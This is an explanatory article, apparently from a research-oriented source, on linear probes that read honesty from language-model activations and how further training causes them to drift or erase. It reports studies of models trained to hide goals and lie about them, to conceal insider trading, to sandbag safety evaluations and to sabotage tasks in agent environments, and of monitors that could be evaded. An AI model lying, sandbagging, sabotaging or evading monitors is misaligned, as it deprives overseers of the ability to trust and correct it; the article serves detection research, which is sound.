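# Training language models so that signs of honesty stay readable in their activations

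## How a probe reads honesty from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes many intermediate values, called activations. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, can often detect from these activations whether the model treats a statement as true or is answering deceptively. Developers would like to use such probes as lie detectors, but further training changes the model's activations, so a probe fitted before that training may fail afterward. If developers train the model on the probe's output, the model may keep lying in ways the probe no longer detects.

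### Why outputs are not enough

A lie and an honest answer can consist of the same words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both models deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one has it, so its denial is a lie and the other's is true. Without the models' written reasoning, a reader could not tell which denial was the lie. A classifier using the models' activations ranked the lie above the honest denial 99.5% of the time. The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, but it could only use information present in the activations.

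A model's text can also fail to match its activations when nobody has planted a goal in it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes sorted true answers from false ones with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than the model's when it wrote its own answers. Part of that gap arises because sorting a given answer is easier than producing one, and guessing already gets half of the cases right. Still, the model gave wrong answers to questions where its activations carried usable evidence about the right one.

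Ordinary training does not obviously close this gap. Demonstrations, human preferences and reward signals all apply to the model's response, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that a capable model may learn to produce responses that look right without behaving as intended. Overseers have other evidence, such as the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that evidence may be getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model and found many of them weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

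### Layers, activations and the probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and the vectors of earlier tokens and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

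An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 80 layers produces 40,000 of them when it processes a 500-token conversation, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which to read. This choice affects the probe's accuracy. When Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each small component of LLaMA-7B's layers, many did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

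The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

z = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b to get z. If z exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2. The products are 1, −1 and 1, so z = 0.8, and a probe with its threshold at zero would flag the text. Geometrically, w is a direction, and z measures how far the activation lies along it.

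To find w and b, researchers need labelled text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, get it by reusing a design from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They put each of 306 true statements into two conversations, one that opens by telling the model it is an honest assistant and one that opens by telling it that it is a deceptive assistant. In both, the user asks for a fact and the reply gives the statement without its last five words, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so that it could still end truthfully or not. The probe reads only the activations at the tokens of this unfinished reply, because if it could also read the instruction, it would merely learn to detect the word "deceptive". Since the reply's words are identical in both versions, any difference in these activations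 comes from the instruction, and the researchers hope it reflects an intention to finish the sentence honestly or dishonestly.

A standard way to fit the probe is logistic regression, which converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For the z of 0.8 above, the probability is about 0.69. A penalty on large weights helps prevent overfitting. A cruder method, which needs no optimisation, subtracts the average activation for honest text from the average for deceptive text and uses the difference as w. With either method, one can score every token of a new response and average the scores.

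A linear probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can separate almost any labelling of those examples, even a random one. This is why large weights are penalized, and why success on the training examples doesn't show that the activations carry information about the labels. Information counts as linearly readable, or decodable, only if a newly fitted linear probe recovers it on examples outside its training set.

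### AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers usually report two numbers for a probe. The first is AUC, also written AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. This equals the share of all deceptive-honest pairs in which the deceptive example scores higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs. The deceptive response scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

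A working alarm needs a threshold, which AUC does not provide. The second number, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, measures how well the probe does at one threshold. Evaluators choose the threshold using a large set of harmless responses, so that the share above it matches the false-positive rate an operator will tolerate, commonly 1%. Recall is the share of deceptive responses above the same threshold.

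A probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can rise sharply while its AUC barely changes. Adding 0.5 to every score in the small example leaves the AUC at 0.83, since the order has not changed, but the old threshold would now wrongly flag far more honest responses. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in probes for harmful prompts after an update to the underlying model. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC among their 18 main comparisons moved by more than 0.0058.

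### The training that comes afterwards

After a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus, developers train it further before release, and often afterward. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example responses and adjust its weights to make each token of those responses more probable.

The adjustment doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, which together are called the adapter. The layer then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. LoRA is a way to store and limit the change, and developers can combine it with any of the training objectives.

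Preference optimisation starts from pairs: a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected one y₂. In the best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the quantity to minimise is

−log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a fixed copy from before it, σ the same squashing function that logistic regression uses, and β a constant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the two logarithms as the amounts by which training has shifted the probability of each response. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one.

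Reinforcement learning doesn't require ready-made answers. The model writes its own responses, and a reward function scores them, for instance by checking a calculation or by running a second model that predicts human approval. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the basic update as the one used in ordinary training, with each generated response weighted by its reward.

A model that chases a reward can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, and maximise

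average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The KL term is the average of log π − log π₀ over text the model writes. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. A large β, as Lambert puts it, keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it change more to increase reward.

None of these objectives contains a term for the activations. Even the KL penalty compares only output probabilities, and two networks can produce the same probabilities from differently arranged activations. So nothing in ordinary training keeps h arranged as it was when w was fitted.

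After more training, a researcher can test a frozen probe, which was fitted on an earlier version of the model and left unchanged, or a fresh probe, which is fitted from scratch, with labels, on the current model's activations. If the frozen probe fails but a fresh one works, the information has moved. This is called drift, and the remedy is to refit the probe. If the fresh probe also fails, the information has probably been erased, though some trace might survive in a form that no linear probe can read.

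A frozen probe can get worse as the model trains, and refitting it may recover only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on a coding task, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell to 0.792. Refitting does better in other experiments. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that retrained probes recovered most of what frozen ones had lost.

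### Apollo Research's deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, early 2025) is the reference point for deception probes. It tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The Apollo team used two training sets, one made up of the paired instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The team deliberately chose data that doesn't look much like the situations that worry safety researchers, to test whether a probe trained on toy cases would also work on more realistic ones.

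The tests put Llama in several such positions. In the roleplaying test, the model plays a character with a motive to lie, such as a dishonest car salesman, and gets a question that touches on that motive. Bajwa and Poesio later reused this test in a version with 371 scenarios. In another test, Llama acts as a trading agent that uses an insider tip and hides it. In a third, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation by pretending not to have dangerous knowledge. Llama wrote the responses itself, which makes the tests more convincing than tests on lies that people had written for it.

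On these datasets the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The team still called this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and one in a thousand is deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 950 responses a day and wrongly flag about 9,990, so fewer than one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive. It would also miss 50 deceptive responses a day, and a model that lies strategically may need only one of them to achieve its aim.

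The 1% false-positive rate may understate how often the probe fires on honest answers to questions that tempt a model to deceive, because it was measured on chat data unrelated to deception. The probe fired far less on that data than on honest responses in the test scenarios. The team's online summary, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, takes this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text about deception. The summary also shows the probe firing on one plainly honest response for no reason the team could find.

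When the team gave the transcript to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether Llama had been deceptive, GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, on which the team had spent more effort. One reader objected under the post that people wanted probes to provide information that the text does not show, and that probes which struggle to beat this baseline don't do that. The objection is fair for these tests, because anyone who read the whole transcript could see most of the deception. It applies less to the later experiment with two identical denials, because a reader could not tell them apart.

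In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that fictional set-ups like these reliably produce strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model told to play a crooked salesman may be trying to mislead someone, or it may just be following an instruction to write a crooked salesman's lines. A probe could have a high AUC in either case.

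## Truth, belief and intent to deceive are different targets

The crooked salesman is hard to label because "deceptive" can refer to several properties of a response. A probe might track any of these:

- truth: whether a statement matches the facts
- belief: whether the model treats the statement as true
- knowing falsehood: whether the model is about to assert something it believes to be false
- role-play: whether someone has told the model to speak as a character

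These targets coincide in the simplest training examples but not in harder ones. If a model says that Paris is in Italy because it was instructed to play a liar, the statement is false, the model's activations probably mark it as false, and the model is playing a role. A probe that separates this response from an honest one could be detecting any of those differences.

| Case | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Is it a knowing falsehood? | Is it role-play? |
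|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| A false sentence in a short story | No | No | No, because the model isn't asserting it | Sometimes |
| A true but misleading statement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A lie that happens to be true | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model, playing a scholar of 1500, says that the Sun circles the Earth | No | Probably not | Depends on whether the model or the character is speaking | Yes |

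An honest mistake should trigger a truth probe but not a lie detector. A misleading truth is harder to detect. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has been in an accident, and the seller, who knows it has, answers that it passed inspection last week. The answer is true and the seller believes it, so none of the four properties reveals the deception. Detecting it requires a probe for the intention to cause a false belief, which Smith and colleagues include in their definition of strategic deception.

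Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning responses that assert at least one statement the model believes to be false, given the conversation up to that point. They deliberately left intention out of this definition. Because only the model's belief counts, the definition covers a statement that the model believes is false but is actually true, and excludes a misleading statement that the model believes is true.

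### Evidence that a model believes something

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a language model because it can't receive the payment, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence of what a model believes. The model may contradict a fact that the conversation clearly proves, for example through a tool's output. It may give one answer when nothing pushes it either way and the opposite answer under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact, as with common knowledge or a goal that researchers trained into it.

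All of this evidence comes from outside the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting a pattern inside them as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The pattern should be accurate, be coherent across logically related statements, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to work out what to write. A probe's AUC is mainly evidence of accuracy, so a probe could score well by reading something that the network computes but never uses.

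Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these requirements to several models. The large models showed strong accuracy and moderate coherence. To test the use requirement, they steered the models, pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model ran, and this reliably changed behaviour.

### Playing a scholar of 1500

A November 2026 experiment gave a less encouraging result on whether models use what truth probes read when they answer. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four open families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models normally called 3 to 6% of that period's false beliefs true. As the scholar, they called 41 to 89% of them true, and truth probe readings also shifted toward "true".

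It would be natural to conclude that the persona changes the model's internal estimate of truth, which in turn changes the answer. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions from the activations. The standard way to remove a direction is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Every text now gets the same reading along u, so later layers can't use whatever that direction carried.

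The persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13%, whereas the models should have gone back to rejecting the scholar's errors if the persona worked through the truth directions. For example, a model that affirmed 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar would still affirm about 57% after a 13% reduction in the effect. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

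So a probe can predict an answer well while reading a state that does little to produce it. Such a probe can still work for monitoring as long as the correlation holds. In the scholar's case, though, the probe's reading changes along with the false answer, so an overseer looking for a mismatch between the two might find none. Using such a probe in training is a bigger worry, because changing the state it reads may not change the answer.

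Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models might hold the same information in a nonlinear form that survives the removal. Removing a direction tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it. The result does not contradict the steering experiments, which show that pushing activations along a direction can influence behaviour.

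Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and concluded that role-play barely changes what a model treats as true. For each persona, they wrote false claims that the person would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per persona, the false claims that the person would have accepted scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before fine-tuning. Claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

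Sturgeon and colleagues also challenged the models' claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models stood by the period falsehoods 14% of the time and by the true claims 65% of the time. They often withdrew a falsehood while staying in character.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that readings were closer to true for falsehoods the persona would accept than for matched falsehoods it would reject, but the shift was too small to place the accepted falsehoods among the true statements. The direction separating the two kinds of falsehood was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model could therefore work out what a character would say while relying little on its own estimate of the truth, which would explain why Ghosh's removals had so little effect.

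Some training changes more than the role a model plays. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama this way, readings on falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested. Anthropic found a similar contrast when it implanted false facts in models. Models trained on synthetic documents stood by the false facts when challenged, while models given them only in a prompt gave them up. Challenging a claim is therefore an easy, if imperfect, way to tell belief from role-play.

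With some personas, it is unclear whose belief a probe should measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. Their probes separated its false denials to enterprise customers from honest denials with an AUC of 99.7%. When a free-tier user asked about the same goal, the AUC fell to 75%, and at a 2% false-positive rate the probe caught 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe's result is correct for the persona that is speaking. An auditor who talks only to the free-tier persona would then learn nothing about the enterprise one.

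*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. A probe fitted on the ordinary assistant persona may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from that role, whatever the probe was meant to track.

### What the labels teach a probe

A truth probe learns from statements labelled true or false. If the statements are well-known facts, the model believes nearly all the true ones and disbelieves nearly all the false ones, so the labels can't show whether the probe detects truth or the model's beliefs. In Apollo Research's instruction pairs, the label records only whether the instruction called for honesty or deception.

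The wording of that instruction matters more than almost any other design choice. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

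The default pair did badly on some realistic tests, including one from MASK, a benchmark that records what a model says without pressure, then gives it a reason to say otherwise. On MASK questions about known facts, the default probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lying correctly classifies it as honest.

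Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe classifies true statements as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. If so, the probe partly detects departures from the role. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

To address this, the researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the default probe's average AUC was 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the researchers picked each winner by its results on the same test. When they picked the winner on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. On new tests built around one kind of deception each,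 the matching probe beat the default in 12 cases out of 16.

Probes trained on labelled examples from each test dataset did far better, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that success may come from quirks of the datasets, but it suggests that the activations held plenty of usable information and that the weaker probe's training labels led it to use the wrong part.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead kept one definition and collected far more varied examples of it. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half with knowing falsehoods and half without. Nearly all of them can be labelled using the transcript or common knowledge, so the same labels can be used for many models. Many transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an earlier exchange, so an honest answer can be followed by a lie, or a lie by a confession. The label is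 based on the last reply, which keeps the probe from simply learning to detect dishonesty anywhere in the conversation.

This design also lets a lie detector catch sabotage, which can happen without any statement. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two test environments for AI agents, some agents had a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

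Those best probes were nonlinear. On Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open model, a small transformer reading many layers and tokens reached 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, while a combination of linear probes reached 0.89. On the other large models in the study, the gap was at most 0.05. FIBS is also largely artificial, as its makers acknowledge, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include written reasoning. In November 2026 the same organisation, FAR.AI, released *SynthDeception*, a set of more realistic but still entirely synthetic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. FAR.AI used these scenarios to train new probes and to test the ones trained on FIBS.

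### Why no probe can define truth

Better labels would still not produce a probe that is right about every sentence. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Jansma's version gives a truth probe this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

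If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it returns FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. Changing the weights or using a more complicated classifier doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the probe's output. In general, no probe can be exactly right about every sentence of a language that can describe the probe, such as English.

Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 does not remove the liar paradox. "This sentence is not true" can then have the value one half, which solves x = 1 − x, but "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is plainly true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or higher, the sentence is plainly false and should score 0.

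Jansma also tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B that had classified 36 ordinary test sentences with 94% accuracy. The probe's scores on the paradoxical sentences were scattered, though it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

The argument rules out a perfect oracle for all of English, but a working monitor doesn't need to be one. A probe used only on claims about chemistry, or about what an agent did with a user's files, never has to judge a sentence about its own score. Belief probes avoid the contradiction even on such sentences, because models can have false beliefs. Suppose a sentence says that a belief probe returns FALSE on it, the model disbelieves the sentence, and the probe correctly returns FALSE. The sentence is then true, and the model is mistaken about it.

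### Choosing the target before training

A developer might add a term to a model's training objective to keep honesty linearly readable. Calculating that term requires labelled examples, and the choice of labels determines what the training preserves.

Labels for truth are the easiest to get, since they come from reference works and can be used with any model, but they don't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. With labels based on instructions, the researcher knows for certain which instruction the model received. But a developer who used the default pair of instructions might preserve a signal that marks a truthful spokesperson as a liar.

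Labels for belief are closest to what people usually mean by honesty, and they have to come from the model itself. In one procedure, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers ask the model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and have a second model, GPT-5, judge any conflicting answers. The pressure can include role-play, so a line spoken in character can be flagged as a possible lie. A model that tells the same lie in both conditions would pass as honest. If training corrects one of the model's misconceptions, its earlier answers no longer show what it believes, so the developer has to collect new ones.

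In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many existing models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Their statements therefore can't simply be labelled as lies. Smith and colleagues argue more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest.

When another model labels the answers used to train a probe, the probe can learn that model's errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, and had an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the answers. They chose a judge that did not share the censorship because they assumed Chinese models would not flag the false answers. If they were right, a developer who used a Chinese model's labels would train the probe to treat those answers as honest.

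## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a probe

Even a probe with well-chosen labels is fitted to the model as it was when the researcher recorded its activations. Developers then keep training the model, usually for reasons unrelated to honesty. They may fine-tune it on medical questions or reward it for working code, without including a probe in the objective. Whether the old probe still works afterward depends on how this training changes the activations it reads.

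### Drift and erasure in a small example

Suppose an activation has only two entries. True statements lie around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), and each entry varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first entry and ignores the second. If the variation follows a bell curve, its AUC is

AUC = Φ( gap / (√2 · spread) )

where the gap is the distance between the two averages along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here the gap is 2 and the spread is 0.5, so the AUC is Φ(2.83), or 0.998.

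Suppose that fine-tuning causes pure drift, rotating every activation by 60 degrees. The true statements move to around (0.5, 0.87) and the false ones to around (−0.5, −0.87). The gap between them along the first entry halves while the spread stays the same, so the frozen probe's AUC falls to Φ(1.41), or 0.92. After a rotation of 90 degrees, that gap is zero and the frozen probe does no better than chance. A fresh probe's weights would lie along the new axis, and its AUC would be 0.998 in both cases.

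In erasure, the two averages move toward each other. If they end up at 0.25 and −0.25, no choice of weights gives an AUC above 0.76, and if they meet, no probe does better than chance.

Training can also shift all the activations by the same amount, which leaves a frozen probe's AUC unchanged but can make its threshold wrong. If training adds 1 to the first entry of each activation, a probe with its threshold at zero classifies half of the false statements as true, up from about 2%.

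| Change in the activations | Frozen probe's AUC | Fresh probe's AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | None needed |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.92 | 0.998 | Refit the probe |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.5 | 0.998 | Refit the probe |
| Shift by 1 along the axis | 0.998 | 0.998 | Reset the threshold |
| Averages move to ±0.25 | 0.76 | 0.76 | No linear probe helps |

Real training can combine these changes. In the coding experiment from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered only about half of what the frozen probe had lost, so drift explains only that part of the loss.

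### Duan's benchmark

In June 2026, Duan published what may be the first systematic test of frozen probes under routine updates. It covers two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and four monitors. One detects harmful requests, one personal information and one high-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Duan fitted each monitor at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data, and then froze it.

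Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. For the six LoRA updates, Duan trained three adapters, one for general instructions, one for refusing harmful requests and one for removing personal information, and tested each as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last update, QLoRA, trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subset, which Duan calls cells.

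Large drops, defined as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, occurred in 1.9% of the 840 quantised cells, compared with 43.3% of the LoRA cells, 43.2% of those with merged adapters and 53.8% of the QLoRA cells. In each of the three adapter groups, 13.75% of cells ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, but no quantised cell fell that low. Duan's explanation is that quantisation tends to keep the activations in place because it is designed to reproduce the original model's behaviour with less compute, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

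The four monitors differed about as much as the updates did. These figures average over all twelve updates, including the nearly harmless ones:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cells with a large drop | Cells below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
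| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |

The monitor for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 AUC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 points.

The monitors that started with the highest AUC also held up best, possibly because a probe can tolerate more rotation when the classes are widely separated. In the small example, if the spread were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the frozen probe would still score 0.998 after a 60-degree rotation. With only four monitors, though, the pattern could have other causes. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained feature that training displaces easily, and some of the adapters were trained on that kind of text. But the adapters that taught refusal left the refusal-compliance monitor fairly stable, so training on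 a behaviour doesn't always ruin the matching probe.

Duan fitted fresh probes in 42 cells to separate drift from erasure. The fresh probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost, so most of the damage in these cells was drift. At that rate, if a frozen probe's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80, a fresh probe would reach about 0.947.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about lie detectors because none of its four monitors tests for truth or deception. All four labels describe the prompt, so the correct label stays the same when the model is updated. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is still harmful. But whether a response is a lie depends on what the model believes and says, and training can change both.

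The monitors also read the last token of the prompt, while deception probes usually read the response. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the benchmark may understate the risk to deception probes.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Refitting a deception probe takes fresh labelled examples of lies, which are hard to get. Label-free realignment avoids this by converting the new model's activations back into the old model's layout. It needs a saved copy of the old model and works in three steps:

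1. Run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, and save the pairs of activations, h_old and h_new, at the same layer and token.
2. Find the matrix A and the constant vector c that bring A·h_new + c as close as possible to h_old, on average over the pairs. A conversion of this form is an affine map.
3. From then on, run only the new model, convert each activation with A and c, and give the result to the old probe with its old weights and threshold.

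In the small example, A would rotate everything back by 60 degrees and c would undo any shift. The frozen probe would then score 0.998 again.

A line of algebra shows the limits of the method. The old probe applied to a converted activation computes

w·(A·h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

and the right-hand side is simply another linear probe on the new model's activations. Realignment therefore can't do better than the best linear probe that someone could fit on the new model with unlimited labels, and it can't undo erasure.

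Duan tested realignment on a separate grid of 216 cells. In 105 of them the frozen probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or reach 0.70, but the recovered scores were high. The personal-information monitor returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the updates, and the harmful-request monitor to between 0.954 and 0.958, against 0.951. The probes got much worse when Duan used a random rotation or shuffled the pairs so that they no longer matched, so the improvement depended on the correspondence between the two models.

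Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured much faster drift. Probes matched to an earlier version of a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, with all three random seeds. Probes also failed completely when moved between models that differed only in their seed. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the original performance in all nine cases.

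Dingeto also tested how complicated the map has to be. Corrections confined to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, and a pure rotation recovered about half. Nearly full recovery required a correction that also stretched or skewed the space, along about 16 to 64 directions, so the drift was more complicated than the rotation in the small example. Dingeto trained models with at most 160 million parameters, and a small network's representations may change far more during training than a finished model's do when an adapter is added.

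Some of Dingeto's experiments actually erased information. One training objective pulled activations toward a reconstruction of themselves from a text description. The model predicted text as well as before, but fresh probes lost accuracy too, so no map could have helped. In another experiment, an extra training term had made chosen words readable from the activations, with fresh-probe AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on two groups of words. After 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without that term, the AUCs fell to 0.79 and 0.81, close to those of a model never trained with it. Ordinary training can therefore erase information, at least when earlier special training was the only reason it was readable.

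Realignment has a further weakness for lie detectors that Duan's monitors could not reveal. The method assumes that the detector should give the same reading for both models on the same text. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to lie about a product, and the unlabelled texts include questions about that product with the model's new answers. The old model may not have represented a lie when processing those texts, so the map would be fitted to make the new model's activations look honest. It is safer to use texts on which nobody expects the model's honesty to have changed, though a developer can't always know which those are.

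Sometimes only the threshold needs adjusting. When Shire and Kim refitted their harmful-prompt probes after an update, the AUC changed by a median of no more than 0.01 in either direction. They also tested a quick check that reruns the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold and counts how many now exceed it. The check flagged 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the undamaged ones.

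### Truth directions before and after post-training

Evidence on truth probes is more encouraging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's finished instruct model. Each version saw four worked examples, then judged whether simple statements were true, such as statements about which country a city is in. The researchers defined the truth direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

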